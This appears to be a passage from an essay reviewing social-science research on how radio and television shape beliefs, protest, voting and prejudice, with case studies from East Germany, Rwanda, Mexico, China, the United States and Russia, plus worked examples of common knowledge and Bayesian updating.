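Within a year of the survey, mass protests had brought down the government. Charles Crabtree, David Darmofal and Holger Kern describe their study of those protests in Good Authority's *How did West German TV affect East German protests?* (2015). They used police records, secret police records and published sources to compile a list of 2,734 protests between September 1989 and March 1990. They compared counties with and without Western television, adjusting for more than 20 social and economic characteristics, and found that access to it made no detectable difference to whether people protested.

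This is evidence against the idea that Western television drove the revolution by showing East Germans what their own channels concealed. It also doesn't support a simple version of escapism, in which television made viewers more contented and therefore less likely to protest. The two influences may have cancelled each other out, or a moderate difference in loyalty may have stopped mattering once the government looked weak. News of the protests could also have reached Dresden by word of mouth. Crabtree and colleagues allowed for protest spreading between counties and for other sources of information, and still found no effect.

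### Spending, aspirations and beliefs about success

West German programmes carried advertisements, which East German television did not show until shortly before reunification. The advertisers had little reason to target East Germans, who could not buy the products. Reunification in 1990 suddenly brought those products into East German shops. Bursztyn and Cantoni used spending surveys from 1993 and 1998 to see whether East Germans who had watched West German television bought different things from those who had not.

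They found no effect on total spending or on borrowing to pay for purchases. The 1993 estimate is precise enough to rule out an increase in total spending of more than about 2%. But former viewers spent their money differently. For each daily minute of advertising that a type of product had received in the 1980s, they spent about 1.5% more on it in 1993 than people from areas without a signal. Soap, toothpaste and similar products had taken up 18% of advertising time, and former viewers spent about 4.4% more on them. By 1998 the difference had disappeared.

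The comparison covers only 11 categories of goods. Without food and drink, the most advertised, the estimate gets larger but is no longer statistically significant. Still, this finding is harder than most to explain by some peculiarity of Dresden. People in a poorer or more remote region would buy less of many things, but to produce this pattern they would have to buy less specifically of what West German television had advertised.

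Other studies look at attitudes. In *The Causal Effect of Watching TV on Material Aspirations*, Hyll and Schneider (2013) found that Western television raised people's material aspirations. In *Exposure to Television and Individual Beliefs*, Hennighausen (2012) found that it made East Germans more likely to believe that success in life depends on effort rather than luck. The difference appeared in surveys from the late 1980s and seems to have lasted up to ten years after reunification. The effect on spending was much shorter, perhaps because the same shops and advertisements soon reached everyone, while a general belief about success depends less on any particular advertisement.

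Viewers also took in some of the news. The East German media censored information about pollution, and the economist Sven Hartmann found in his doctoral dissertation that access to Western reporting on the subject made people more worried about pollution. East Germans therefore used Western television for more than escapism.

### Votes for extreme parties

Friehe and colleagues studied elections from 1990 to 1999 in Saxony, the state that includes Dresden. They compared the 79 municipalities that had been without Western television with the 347 that had been able to receive it.

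Far-right parties did slightly worse in the municipalities that had received West German television, by 0.2 percentage points in 1990 and 0.4 to 0.5 points in 1998 and 1999. These differences are small in absolute terms but not trivial, since the parties averaged only 2.6% of the vote over the decade. Parties that Friehe and colleagues class as far left also did worse, by 1.1 points in 1990 and 1.3 to 1.8 points in 1994, but the gap had closed by the end of the decade. Turnout was 2.8 points higher in 1990, and that difference also faded.

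The far-left result seems hard to reconcile with Kern and Hainmueller's. The main party in that group was the PDS, the successor to the SED. In early 1989 young people with Western television were more supportive of the SED's rule, yet by the end of 1990 electoral support for its successor was lower in places with Western television. The two studies cover different people, since one surveyed mainly the young and the other counted all of Saxony's voters. People may also have found the SED's rule tolerable while they had no alternative and voted against its successor once they did, in which case the loyalty in the survey was real but shallow.

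### Attitudes to foreigners

East Germans rarely met foreigners, who made up about 1% of the population. Hornuf and colleagues argue that Western television partly made up for this lack of contact. In a sample week in 1980, 36 of 141 programmes on ARD and ZDF had foreign content, compared with 20 of 138 on the two East German channels. Only five of those 20 came from outside the Eastern bloc. By 1988 about 20% of programmes in both East and West had foreign content, but the foreign content on East German channels still came mostly from communist countries.

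Hornuf and colleagues found that far-right parties won fewer votes in areas with Western television in national elections from 1994 to 2017. These areas also had fewer arson attacks on refugee housing, and their residents had more positive attitudes toward foreigners.

The political gap between the areas grew over time, although a direct effect of television should have faded. Everyone could watch the same channels from 1990, and by 2017 many voters were too young to remember television before then. Parents may have passed on their attitudes, and the arrival of many refugees in the 2010s may have made existing differences matter more. Or the areas may have been growing apart for reasons unrelated to television.

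The newest study of this kind, *Western TV and Crimes against Foreigners in East Germany* (Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka, 2026), looks at violence just after reunification. It uses newspaper reports of 236 cases of murder, attempted murder and arson against foreigners between January 1991 and June 1993. The 25 counties that had lacked Western television averaged 3.1 cases per 100,000 residents, and the 190 that had received it averaged 1.5. After adjusting for unemployment, population density, the share of foreigners and distance to the West, Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka estimate that Western television reduced the rate by 1.9 cases per 100,000, or about 60% of the rate in counties without it. The 95% confidence interval runs from almost no reduction to a reduction of 3.7 cases.

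The two groups of counties also differed in other ways. Those without Western television were on average 162 kilometres by road from the old border with the West, compared with 68 for the others. Their unemployment was slightly higher, and the Nazis had won 37% of the vote there in 1932, against 33.5% in the others. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka report that their result holds when they adjust for these differences. Distance is the hardest to adjust for because it is closely correlated with the signal (−0.91).

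### Less schooling

*Mixed Signals from the West*, a study by Hartmann and Andrea Bernini (Hartmann, 2026), found that Western television was associated with less education. Among 4,453 East Germans interviewed in 1990, those from areas with Western television had 0.41 fewer years of schooling than those from areas without it, and were 7.3 percentage points less likely to have finished upper secondary or higher education. Hartmann and Bernini argue that Western programmes promoted individualism and consumption, while East German schools taught socialist morality and rewarded conformity, so viewers saw less point in staying in education.

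Their best evidence is that they found no effect on people who had finished their education before Western television arrived. If schools around Dresden had always kept pupils longer, the older group should show a difference too.

Hartmann and Bernini's proposed explanation, that viewers valued the regime's education less, is harder to reconcile with the other studies. They support it with answers from the same 3,564 people whom Kern and Hainmueller found to be more loyal if they watched. Viewers could have felt attached to East Germany and still disliked its schools, but the two accounts are in tension. The findings on political interest are also in tension, because Hartmann and Bernini report that former viewers were less interested in politics, whereas Friehe and colleagues found that people in the areas without a signal discussed politics less.

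### The pattern across outcomes

| Outcome | Effect of access to Western television | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Support for the regime | 0.19 to 0.26 points higher on a four-point scale | Present in 1984 and 1988–89 |
| Exit visa applications | 2.8 per 1,000 residents instead of 6.0 | Every year from 1985 to 1988 |
| Protest | None detected | September 1989 to March 1990 |
| Total spending | None detected | 1993 and 1998 |
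| Spending on advertised goods | 1.5% higher per daily minute of advertising | Gone by 1998 |
| Belief in effort over luck | Stronger | Up to ten years after reunification |
| Far-left vote in Saxony | 1.1 to 1.8 points lower | Gone by 1998–99 |
| Far-right vote in Saxony | 0.2 to 0.5 points lower | Still present in 1998–99 |
| Turnout in Saxony | 2.8 points higher in 1990 | Under one point by 1998–99 |
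| Hostility to foreigners | Lower | Gap in far-right votes still present in 2017 |
| Murder and arson against foreigners | 1.9 fewer cases per 100,000 residents | Measured only for 1991–93 |
| Schooling | 0.41 fewer years | Measured in 1990 |

Western television did little to turn East Germans against their government while it was in power. It moderately increased loyalty, which was unexpected, and had no visible effect on protest. Its effects on tastes and general outlook are more consistent. Former viewers wanted more material goods, bought more of the products they had seen advertised, believed more strongly that effort leads to success, and seem to have been less hostile to foreigners.

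This pattern supports only part of the view that audiences use television for their own ends. East Germans chose Western channels largely for entertainment, and the political consequences were not what Western governments had hoped for. But they did not watch films to change their priorities or their opinion of foreigners. As with Mediaset, viewers seem to have absorbed things they were not looking for.

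### One natural experiment, many papers

The table makes the evidence look broader than it is, because every row depends on much the same comparison. Friehe and colleagues use Bursztyn and Cantoni's signal map, as do Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka. Hornuf and colleagues use a map by Crabtree and colleagues, as do Hartmann and Bernini. Both maps come from the same signal model and use the signal strength in Dresden as the cutoff, so they divide East Germany in nearly the same way. Researchers have also used this divide to study crime, smoking, fertility and family life, and Slavtchev and Wyrwich (2017) used it to study entrepreneurship. In total, researchers have used it to test at least 15 outcomes.

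Testing so many outcomes makes some false findings likely. If Western television had no effect on anything, 15 independent tests at the usual 5% level would produce at least one significant result more than half the time. Journals also tend to publish positive results more readily, so some tests that found nothing may be unpublished.

The tests aren't independent, however. The 25 counties without a signal form two clusters, in two corners of the country. If the southeastern corner differed from the rest of East Germany in some unrecorded way, that difference could affect its votes, its crime rate and its attitudes to foreigners. Three papers would then seem to confirm each other when their results shared the same error. The evidence is therefore closer to two independent comparisons than to 15, and the Saxon election study uses only one of them.

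The explanations are also less certain because the studies rely on the same map of reception. Researchers have attributed the effects to entertainment, advertising, foreigners on screen and individualist values, but viewers received all of these together. Fieles-Ahmad and Kvasnicka acknowledge that they cannot test why Western television reduced violence, because its content did not vary between regions. Western television might have reduced hostility to foreigners by showing them on screen, or through some other change it caused.

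The most convincing results include a second pattern that a regional peculiarity would not easily explain. Spending differed most for the most heavily advertised goods. Schooling differed only for people young enough to have been affected. The loyalty result appeared in Greifswald as well as Dresden, though with few respondents. The studies of far-right voting and anti-foreigner violence lack such a check, so they depend more on the assumption that the two corners differed from the rest of the country only in television reception.

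## Do broadcasts change beliefs or expectations about other people?

The four views disagree first about whether broadcasts change listeners' minds. Those who think that whoever controls radio can sway a nation assume that they do, and the Italian and East German studies also seem to show changes in people's own tastes and outlook. The view drawn from Rwanda is that listeners can keep the same opinions and still act differently, because a broadcast changes what they expect their neighbours and the authorities to do. Most of the evidence so far fits either explanation, but researchers have run several experiments to try to tell them apart.

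### How a public message can work without persuading anyone

A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on without end. Ten people who read the same leaflet at home all know what it says, but none of them knows whether the others have read it. If they hear the same words together from a loudspeaker in the square, each of them also knows that the others heard them.

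Expectations about other people matter for anything that is dangerous or pointless to do alone, such as protesting, joining a mob or breaking with a local custom. Hager, Kazakbaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Mutual Knowledge of Social Norms and Political Behavior*, point out that correcting a person's mistaken idea of what most people think may not be enough to change her behaviour, because she may expect everyone else to stay mistaken.

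Suppose ten people dislike their mayor, and eight of them would protest outside the town hall if enough others went. The table shows how many people go, depending on how many others everyone expects to see there.

| People | Others each one needs | Everyone expects no others | Everyone expects 2 others | Everyone expects 6 others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0 go | 3 go | 3 go |
| 3 | 4 | 0 go | 0 go | 3 go |
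| 2 | 6 | 0 go | 0 go | 2 go |
| 2 | Would never go | 0 go | 0 go | 0 go |
| Total | | 0 | 3 | 8 |

At first everyone expects the others to stay at home, so nobody goes. Then the local radio station announces a protest at noon. If all ten know that the others heard it, and the announcement leads them to expect at least six others to go, eight people turn up, even though they dislike the mayor no more than before. If each person received the same announcement in a sealed letter instead, nobody might come, because each would still expect to be alone.

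Common knowledge makes the protest possible but does not guarantee it, because all ten could hear the announcement and still expect each other to ignore it. A dominant station has an advantage here, because people know their neighbours listen to it and may treat it as a guide to what those neighbours will do.

Persuasion and coordination can also work together. Suppose the station persuades two people to protest whatever the others do, one who would otherwise have waited for two others to protest and one who would have waited for four. The remaining two people who need two others see them and join, which makes four protesters. That is enough for the remaining two who need four, and then for the last two, who need six. Eight people protest, although the station persuaded only two of them. The militia spillovers in Rwanda could have arisen in a similar way.

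### A soap opera about reconciliation

In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media* (2009), Paluck tested whether a radio soap opera could improve relations between Rwandans ten years after the genocide. *Musekeweya* ("New Dawn") is about two fictional communities whose conflict resembles the one between Hutu and Tutsi. Its characters explain how violence develops, and some befriend people from the other community and defy leaders who call for war.

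Paluck matched 12 communities in pairs and chose one from each pair at random to hear *Musekeweya*. The other heard a soap opera about health. In each community, 40 adults met once a month for a year to listen together to four 20-minute episodes.

At the end of the year, the *Musekeweya* listeners were no more likely than the others to believe the seven points the programme taught, such as that bystanders share responsibility for violence. On one point, whether people can recover from trauma, they had moved away from the programme's message. But they differed from the others on four of the five statements that Paluck classed as social norms. If someone would otherwise have had a 50% chance of advising their children to marry within their own group, a year of *Musekeweya* lowered it to about 40%.

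The groups also behaved differently. At a farewell party the researchers gave each community a stereo to share, and someone would usually propose handing it to a local official. Paluck counted seven dissenting opinions and seven comments about the group's ability to cooperate across the six *Musekeweya* groups, compared with one of each across the six groups that had followed the health programme.

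Paluck concludes that the programme changed perceived norms and behaviour without changing personal beliefs, but her questions do not cleanly separate norms from beliefs. Some of the "norm" statements, such as "It is naive to trust", are closer to personal opinions. The programme had no measurable effect on agreement with the statement that most clearly describes other people, "There is mistrust in my community". Agreement with some of the belief statements also could not have risen much. For example, agreement that mixed marriages contribute to peace averaged about 3.6 on a four-point scale in both groups.

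Her group discussions are better evidence. In private interviews, both sets of listeners reported similarly high mistrust in their communities. In the discussions, in front of their neighbours, 39% of comments from the health groups flatly denied that there was any mistrust, compared with 7% from the *Musekeweya* groups. The programme seems to have made people more willing to acknowledge this mistrust in public.

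### The same programme in public and in private

Everyone in Paluck's experiment listened in a group, so she could not tell how much listening together mattered. A 2013 experiment in Mexico varied this. It took place in San Bartolomé Quialana, a town of about 2,500 people in the state of Oaxaca, where steep slopes keep the sound of the town hall's loudspeaker from reaching some neighbourhoods. With UNESCO's support, the organisers used the loudspeaker to broadcast a 57-minute soap opera about a loving husband who becomes violent.

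The organisers invited randomly chosen households within the loudspeaker's reach to listen together in a cafeteria next to the town hall. Other households in that area could listen from home. Beyond the loudspeaker's reach, the organisers gave randomly chosen households the programme on a CD and hinted that few others had it. The remaining households there got nothing. Over the next few days, interviewers surveyed 340 people across the town.

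The CD had no detectable effect. Compared with people in the CD households, those invited to the cafeteria were:

- 20 percentage points more likely to sign a petition for a support group on violence against women
- 20 points more likely to say they would step in or call the police if a neighbour beat his wife
- 16 points more likely to say they would bring up a child to see housework as equally the responsibility of men

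They were also more likely, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation, to think that the town saw such violence as a serious problem. But they were more pessimistic about whether the next generation of men would be less violent, perhaps because they now realised how common the violence was.

Only about a quarter of the invited households went to the cafeteria, so just knowing that the whole neighbourhood could hear the programme may have had an effect. Uninvited people within reach of the loudspeaker also perceived more disapproval of violence among those around them, though the evidence that their own attitudes and intentions changed is weaker.

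This is the most direct evidence that a message's effect can depend on its being public. The CD listeners heard the same story, including lines saying that the citizens of Quialana believe beating women is wrong. But the organisers drew lots only within each area, so the comparison between public and private listening depends on the two sides of the slope being alike, as they appeared to be in a housing survey. The experiment also tested only one hour of radio in one town, and the public listeners may simply have learned which answers were now respectable.

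People who heard the programme in public also gave different answers about their own opinions, so the results don't show that those opinions stayed the same. Learning that others disapprove of something may be one way people come to disapprove of it themselves.

### Government radio and trust between Hutu and Tutsi

Rwandans have good reason to hide ethnic hostility, because the post-genocide government can jail people for "genocide ideology" and has informants in the villages. Critics have therefore argued that the reconciliation it reports is only for show. The government's station, Radio Rwanda, now promotes a shared Rwandan identity. *Erasing Ethnicity?* (Blouin and Mukand, 2019) tested whether the station affected behaviour that nobody was watching. As in studies of RTLM, hills determine which villages can receive the broadcasts.

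A study of 438 farmers from 52 villages included a trust game, played in 2013 and 2014. One player received 600 francs, about a day's wage, and decided how much to pass to a partner from another village. The experimenters doubled whatever the first player passed, and the partner could return as much as they liked. A die roll determined whether a player's choices stayed confidential or were written on a board for everyone to see.

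In the confidential game, players from villages with Radio Rwanda offered partners of the other ethnicity about 150 francs more than players from villages without it, where the average offer was 325 francs. Reception made no clear difference to offers within an ethnic group, or to any offers in the public game. Players without reception seemed to offer the other group more in the public game than in the confidential one, although that difference was not always statistically significant. Players with reception made similar offers in both games. If the station had merely taught people how to behave in public, the effect should have appeared in the public game.

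This result comes from only 92 players, and in the raw averages people in villages with reception were less generous. The effect appears only after adjusting for district and distances to towns and transmitters. Blouin and Mukand also note that people in the two kinds of village may not have trusted the promise of confidentiality equally. How much people pass to a partner also depends partly on how much they expect back. Listeners may have come to expect better treatment from the other group without liking it any more, so the private game does not fully separate beliefs from expectations.

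A memory test avoids most of these problems. The researchers showed each person photographs of four Hutu and four Tutsi men, read out a neutral remark about each, and later asked which man went with which remark. People presumably thought the test was about memory, so they had no reason to pretend. When they made mistakes, they confused two men of the same ethnicity 86% of the time on average, compared with about 42% expected from guessing. This share was 10 to 13 percentage points lower in villages with Radio Rwanda. The difference shows that listeners paid less attention to ethnicity, but not that they felt more goodwill.

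The amount of listening may explain why this study points to changes within people while Paluck's points to norms. Her participants heard 16 hours of *Musekeweya* over a year, whereas Radio Rwanda had been promoting the new identity for about a decade.

### Propaganda as a display of strength

Governments also broadcast messages that hardly anyone believes. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that such propaganda can still help them, because only a strong state could force so much of it on people. Abandoned Footnotes' *Propaganda as Signaling* (2015), a blog post about Huang's article of the same name, compares this to the historian Paul Veyne's account of Trajan's Column in Rome. The column's carvings spiral up 30 metres, and nobody on the ground can make out the scenes above the first two turns. In Veyne's view, the column displayed the emperor's greatness whether or not anyone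 could follow the story.

Huang surveyed students at a Chinese university who had to take political education courses. Only 8% said they studied for them even somewhat actively. Students who remembered more of the material were no more satisfied with the government, but they were more likely to think it was strong and less willing to take part in dissent. Abandoned Footnotes suggests that more able students might simply have judged the government's strength more accurately. Huang adjusted for academic standing, which makes this less likely, but students still decided how closely to follow the courses.

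In *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda* (2018), Huang randomly assigned 598 people in China to read one of three crude pieces of real propaganda, such as a poem idolising President Xi Jinping, or none. On a 100-point scale, the propaganda lowered people's views of the country and its government by about four points and their willingness to protest by about seven. Persuasion cannot explain this combination, because opinion turned against the government while intended behaviour moved in its favour. Adena and colleagues, by contrast, treated a backfire in behaviour in Germany as a sign that listeners had changed their minds.

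A later experiment with 895 Chinese internet users supports only part of this account. Participants saw one of four propaganda messages or none, then answered questions about their own views and those of an average person. The messages raised participants' own support for the government by about four percentage points and their estimate of other people's support by about nine. They did not improve participants' own opinion of the state's ability to keep order, but led them to think that others would rate it more highly. Participants also expected others to be less willing to protest, but were no less willing overall to protest themselves. The deterrent effect in Huang's experiment may therefore depend on the messages used or be less reliable than it first appeared.

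Propaganda can change opinions too, at least for a while. According to *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, rousing nationalist videos increased anti-foreign sentiment among Chinese viewers, and the effect was still measurable five to seven days later. But in two large experiments reported in *The Paradox of Soft Propaganda*, Zhang and Liu found that propaganda packaged as entertainment did not strengthen people's emotional attachment to the government.

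### What would settle the question

If broadcasts work by coordinating people, their effect should vanish when the broadcaster loses power, because listeners no longer expect the authorities or their neighbours to act on what it says. If broadcasts change beliefs, some of the effect should remain. The end of the killing in Rwanda can't distinguish between these explanations, because the RPF had won the war and its army would have stopped the killing whatever RTLM's listeners believed. Adena and colleagues' evidence can't either, because it all comes from before the Nazi regime fell. A better test would compare antisemitism after 1945 in places that had had good and bad radio reception under the Nazis.

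Even that test would not be decisive, because coordination can outlast the broadcaster that started it. In the example of the mayor, once eight people protest every week, each can see the other seven and doesn't need an announcement to come back. Beliefs can also fade quickly, as East Germans' preference for advertised products apparently did by 1998. Other observations would separate the two explanations more clearly.

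| Situation | If the broadcast changed beliefs | If it changed expectations |
|---|---|---|
| People receive the same message privately | Similar effect | Little or no effect |
| Nobody can see what people do | Effect remains | Much smaller effect |
| A listener's neighbours cannot hear the station | Effect on the listener remains | Much smaller effect |
| The broadcaster loses power | Effect fades gradually | Effect vanishes unless the behaviour sustains itself |

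Secret ballots are better evidence of changed beliefs than denunciations or killings. Joining the Nazi party, denouncing a neighbour and joining a militia all depended heavily on what others would do or allow. People gain little from coordinating a vote that nobody sees, although some like to back a winner. This favours persuasion as the explanation for the German vote in 1930 and the Italian election results. The vote of March 1933 is less clear, because frightened voters may have doubted that the ballot was secret.

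None of the experiments combines the two most useful tests, which are to vary whether people hear a message in public and whether others can see how they respond. The Quialana experiment did the first, but measured answers and signatures that an interviewer could see. Blouin and Mukand did the second, but did not vary whether people listened alone. A stronger experiment would randomly assign many towns to hear the same programme in public or in private, measure both visible and hidden behaviour, and repeat the measurements after the source had lost its authority.

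The answer to this question determines how far the effects of broadcasting carry over to sources that people consult alone, including AI models. A private source can change someone's beliefs, but it doesn't show them that others have received the same message. If RTLM brought the killing forward by showing militiamen that others were ready, the same message given to each of them privately would have had much less effect. A private source could still coordinate people if they all knew that everyone consulted it and got much the same answers. Describing what others think may not be enough, since the CD did that in Quialana without any detectable effect.

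## Does a lack of rivals make a broadcaster more persuasive?

The four views also disagree about competition. If control of a medium can sway a nation, having no rivals should help a great deal, because nobody contradicts the message. But people may not believe reports from a station they know the government controls, and they can usually recognise a state monopoly.

A broadcaster's total effect depends on how many people listen and how much it changes each of them. A lack of rivals could increase either one, but the two sides of the debate often don't distinguish between audience size and the effect on each listener.

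### What a listener should make of a favourable report

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 50% chance that the government is managing the economy well. A radio station then reports that it is. How far this should change her mind depends on how likely the station was to give the same report if the economy was doing badly. If the station always reports good news when there is some, Bayes' rule gives her new belief as

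p/(p + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is what she believed before and b is the chance of a favourable report when things are going badly.

1. She thinks the station is honest 90% of the time and otherwise reports favourably whatever the facts. Then b is 0.1, and her belief rises to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1), or about 91%.
2. She thinks the station always reports favourably. Then b is 1, and her belief stays at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1), or 50%.

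The same report shifts her belief by 41 percentage points in the first case and not at all in the second. If she thought the station was honest half the time, her belief would end up at 67%.

Even the more trusted station cannot shift her belief on average if she is right about how honest it is. Her belief would rise to 91% after good news, which she would hear 55% of the time, and fall to zero after bad news, which she would hear 45% of the time. The average is the 50% she started with. *The Fox News Effect* (DellaVigna and Kaplan, 2007) describes this as the prediction of rational expectations theories, in which voters filter out bias. A slanted station gains on average only if its audience underestimates the slant. If listeners think a government mouthpiece is 90% honest, it can raise their belief to 91% whatever the facts.

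Now suppose a rival broadcaster reports that the economy is doing badly. The listener believes that the rival is also honest 90% of the time, but that it criticises the government whatever the facts the other 10% of the time.

| What she thinks of the first station | Her belief after its report alone | Her belief after both reports |
|---|---|---|
| Honest 90% of the time | 91% | 50% |
| Always favourable | 50% | 9% |

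In both rows, the government gains 41 points by keeping the rival off the air. In the first row, the rival would have cancelled out a persuasive report from the government's station. In the second, the government's station persuades nobody, but without the rival the listener never hears the bad news. A government can therefore benefit from a monopoly even if nobody believes its station, so the two sides of the dispute are less opposed than they seem.

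The example assumes that she draws no conclusion from the rival's absence. If she knows the government closes stations that criticise it, the closure itself is a reason to think things are going badly.

### Persuasion rates with and without competition

If a lack of rivals made a broadcaster much more persuasive to each listener, persuasion rates should be higher for monopolies than for stations with competitors. Fox News is the best-studied station with competitors. It began in October 1996, and by November 2000 local cable companies carried it in about 20% of American towns. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared how the Republican presidential vote changed from 1996 to 2000 in 9,256 towns, some with the channel and some without. Fox News raised the Republican share by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points. It was far from dominant, since CNN and the broadcast networks were available in every town, and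 twice as many Americans had watched CNN in the past week as had watched Fox News.

DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated persuasion rates using two definitions of a viewer. The narrow one counts people whose diaries showed at least one full half-hour of the channel in a week, and the broad one counts anyone who remembered watching it in the past seven days. Comparing towns within the same congressional district, they found that cable access added 3.7 percentage points to the narrow audience and an estimated 12.7 points to the broad one, with a vote effect of 0.42 points. After a small adjustment (a factor of 1.024) for turnout and for people who already voted Republican, the persuasion rate is 11.6% for the narrow audience (1.024 × 0.42/3.71) and 3.4% for the broad one (1.024 × 0.42/12.71). Comparing towns within the same county gives rates of 28.3% and 8.3%.

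The table compares these rates with published rates for German radio, Russia's independent channel NTV and a newspaper experiment that DellaVigna and Kaplan include in their comparison. The ranges for Fox News are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors, and each covers both the district and the county estimate.

| Medium | Rivals | Behaviour | Persuasion rate | Uncertainty |
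|---|---|---|---|---|
| German radio, 1930 | No other lawful radio, but opposition newspapers | Not voting Nazi | 36.8% | 21.0% to 73.6%, depending on how many voters each subscription reached |
| German radio, March 1933 | No other lawful radio, and the government was closing opposition newspapers | Voting Nazi | 9.8% | 5.6% to 19.6%, for the same reason |
| NTV, 1999 | National channels under government influence | Voting for anti-Putin parties | 7.7% | Effect varied with viewers' other sources of news |
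| Fox News, 2000, broad audience | CNN and the broadcast networks | Voting Republican | 3.4% to 8.3% | 0.4% to 14% |
| Fox News, 2000, narrow audience | CNN and the broadcast networks | Voting Republican | 11.6% to 28.3% | 1.5% to 48% |
| Free subscription to the *Washington Post*, 2005 | Other newspapers, television and radio | Voting Democratic | 10.9% | Based on about 1,000 people |

The monopoly produced both the highest rate in the table and a rate close to that of a free newspaper. Even when corrected for the calculation error described earlier, the 1933 rate of about 25% falls within the range for Fox News. These rates give no evidence that the Nazis' monopoly gave them unusual power over each listener, but the ranges are wide enough that there could still be a real difference.

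Radio could also have large effects in a competitive market. Father Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had tens of millions of American listeners in the 1930s and turned against President Franklin Roosevelt before the 1936 election. In *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, Tianyi Wang (2021) used differences in reception caused by hills and other terrain to isolate the effect of his broadcasts. One standard deviation more exposure reduced Roosevelt's vote share by about two percentage points. In Germany, where nobody could answer the broadcasts on air, a typical difference in reception changed the Nazi vote share by only 0.5 to 0.8 points. The larger effect does not show that Coughlin influenced each listener more, because he may have had more listeners than the German broadcasts did where reception was good.

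### Why the rates are not strictly comparable

How researchers count the audience affects the persuasion rate as much as anything about the broadcaster does. Switching between the two definitions of a Fox News viewer changes the rate by a factor of 3.4, almost as large as the gap between the two German elections. For a station that people hear all day in cafés and at neighbours' houses, there is no obvious equivalent of the half-hour diary entry.

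The rates also mix different kinds of change. Fox News seems to have both won over Democrats and brought new Republican voters to the polls. It raised the number of votes cast by about 1.8% in the comparison within counties, although the district comparison shows no clear effect. *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, a later chapter by DellaVigna and Kaplan, therefore calculates a separate mobilisation rate for people who would not otherwise have voted. A Democrat who switches changes the margin by two votes, twice as much as a new Republican voter does. The German rate for 1930 measures dissuasion instead.

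Length of exposure differs too. The German campaign of 1933 lasted five weeks, whereas some American towns had received Fox News for four years.

Even the underlying data can change. In *Bias in Cable News*, Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) checked the Fox News study against more accurate records and found that nearly 40% of the places counted as lacking the channel in 2000 actually had it on cable. With corrected data, the effect on the vote falls to between 0.26 and 0.36 points. The rate for canvassing in New Haven also fell, from 26.3% in DellaVigna and Kaplan's comparison to 15.6% in the later survey by DellaVigna and Gentzkow.

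These cases also differ in many ways besides dominance. Weimar Germany was a collapsing democracy, while the United States in 2000 was a rich and stable one. So comparing a few rates from different countries could not isolate the effect of competition, even if researchers had measured them all in the same way.

### Competition within a single market

Comparisons within one country remove some of these differences. DellaVigna and Kaplan found that the Fox News effect was smaller in towns with more cable channels. Ten extra channels reduced it by 0.13 to 0.19 percentage points, or between a fifth and nearly half of the average effect. Only the larger estimate is statistically significant.

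This may not be evidence that rivals weaken persuasion, because most of the extra channels were probably not rival sources of news. Viewers in every town could already get CNN and the broadcast networks. DellaVigna and Kaplan note that people with more channels may have watched less Fox News. In that case, competition reduced the channel's audience but may not have changed how persuasive it was to those who still watched.

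The Russian evidence bears more directly on this question. Before the parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three-quarters of Russians could receive it. *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011) reports that access to NTV reduced the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points and raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points. An earlier version of the paper (2009) also reports that NTV had a smaller effect on people who used other sources of political news and on those who knew more about politics.

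That is what one would expect if rivals reduce the effect on each viewer. But people who look for several sources of news probably already have firmer opinions, and might have resisted NTV even if it had been their only source. NTV also had a larger effect on retired people, who watched much more television than people with jobs, so some of the variation may reflect hours of viewing.

NTV was the rival in this case. Its large effect suggests that a newcomer can be persuasive when the other national channels all favour the government, perhaps because it reports things viewers have not already heard. The government's dominance may have made its supporters easier to win over once somebody challenged it.

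Martin and Yurukoglu studied how the influence of Fox News grew as its audience did. They relied on differences in its channel number across local cable line-ups, because people watch a channel more when its number is low. Where Fox News was one standard deviation lower in the line-up, people watched about 2.5 more minutes of it a week, and this extra viewing raised the Republican vote share by 0.3 percentage points among the viewers it affected. Satellite subscribers, whose channel numbers were the same nationwide, did not watch more Fox News where its cable number was lower, so cable companies do not appear to have given it low numbers where it was already popular.

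Using a statistical model of viewing and voting, Martin and Yurukoglu estimate how much lower the Republican share of the presidential vote would have been without Fox News on cable:

- 0.46 percentage points in 2000
- 3.59 points in 2004
- 6.34 points in 2008

They attribute the growth to a larger audience and a more conservative slant. Fox News gained influence even as a rival cable channel, MSNBC, moved to the left and the competition became more openly partisan. The 2008 figure is larger than the 2.9 points that Adena and colleagues attribute to Nazi radio in March 1933, but it depends heavily on the model, since the line-up changed viewing by only a few minutes a week. Still, a channel can apparently have a large effect on the vote without being close to a monopoly.

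The same model implies that the cable news channels could influence elections much more if one owner controlled them all. It also implies that Fox News was far more conservative than an audience-maximising channel would have been. An owner who slants the news therefore loses some viewers to rival channels, and would lose fewer if it owned all the channels.

### Do people discount sources they know to be slanted?

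If viewers learn to allow for a channel's slant, its influence should fade. DellaVigna and Kaplan argue that the conservative slant of Fox News should have been clear by 2000, yet they found no sign that its effect had shrunk by 2004. The Republican vote grew by a further 0.2 points between those elections in towns that had received the channel by 2000, although chance or a larger audience could explain that. They favour the explanation that viewers do not allow enough for bias.

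Some evidence from outside politics supports this. DellaVigna and Kaplan cite an experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore in which people gave advice too much weight even though they knew their advisers had an incentive to mislead them. They also cite Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar, who found that small investors follow recommendations from analysts with a conflict of interest.

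Russian television in Ukraine is a harder test, because its political agenda was conspicuous and Ukrainians had national channels of their own. Most of those channels took the opposite side after Russia annexed Crimea in March 2014. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Leonid Peisakhin and Arturas Rozenas (2018) compared places in Ukraine that could and could not receive the Russian analogue signal. They found that the signal substantially increased the vote for pro-Russian parties and candidates in both of the 2014 national elections, mainly by changing how people voted rather than whether they voted.

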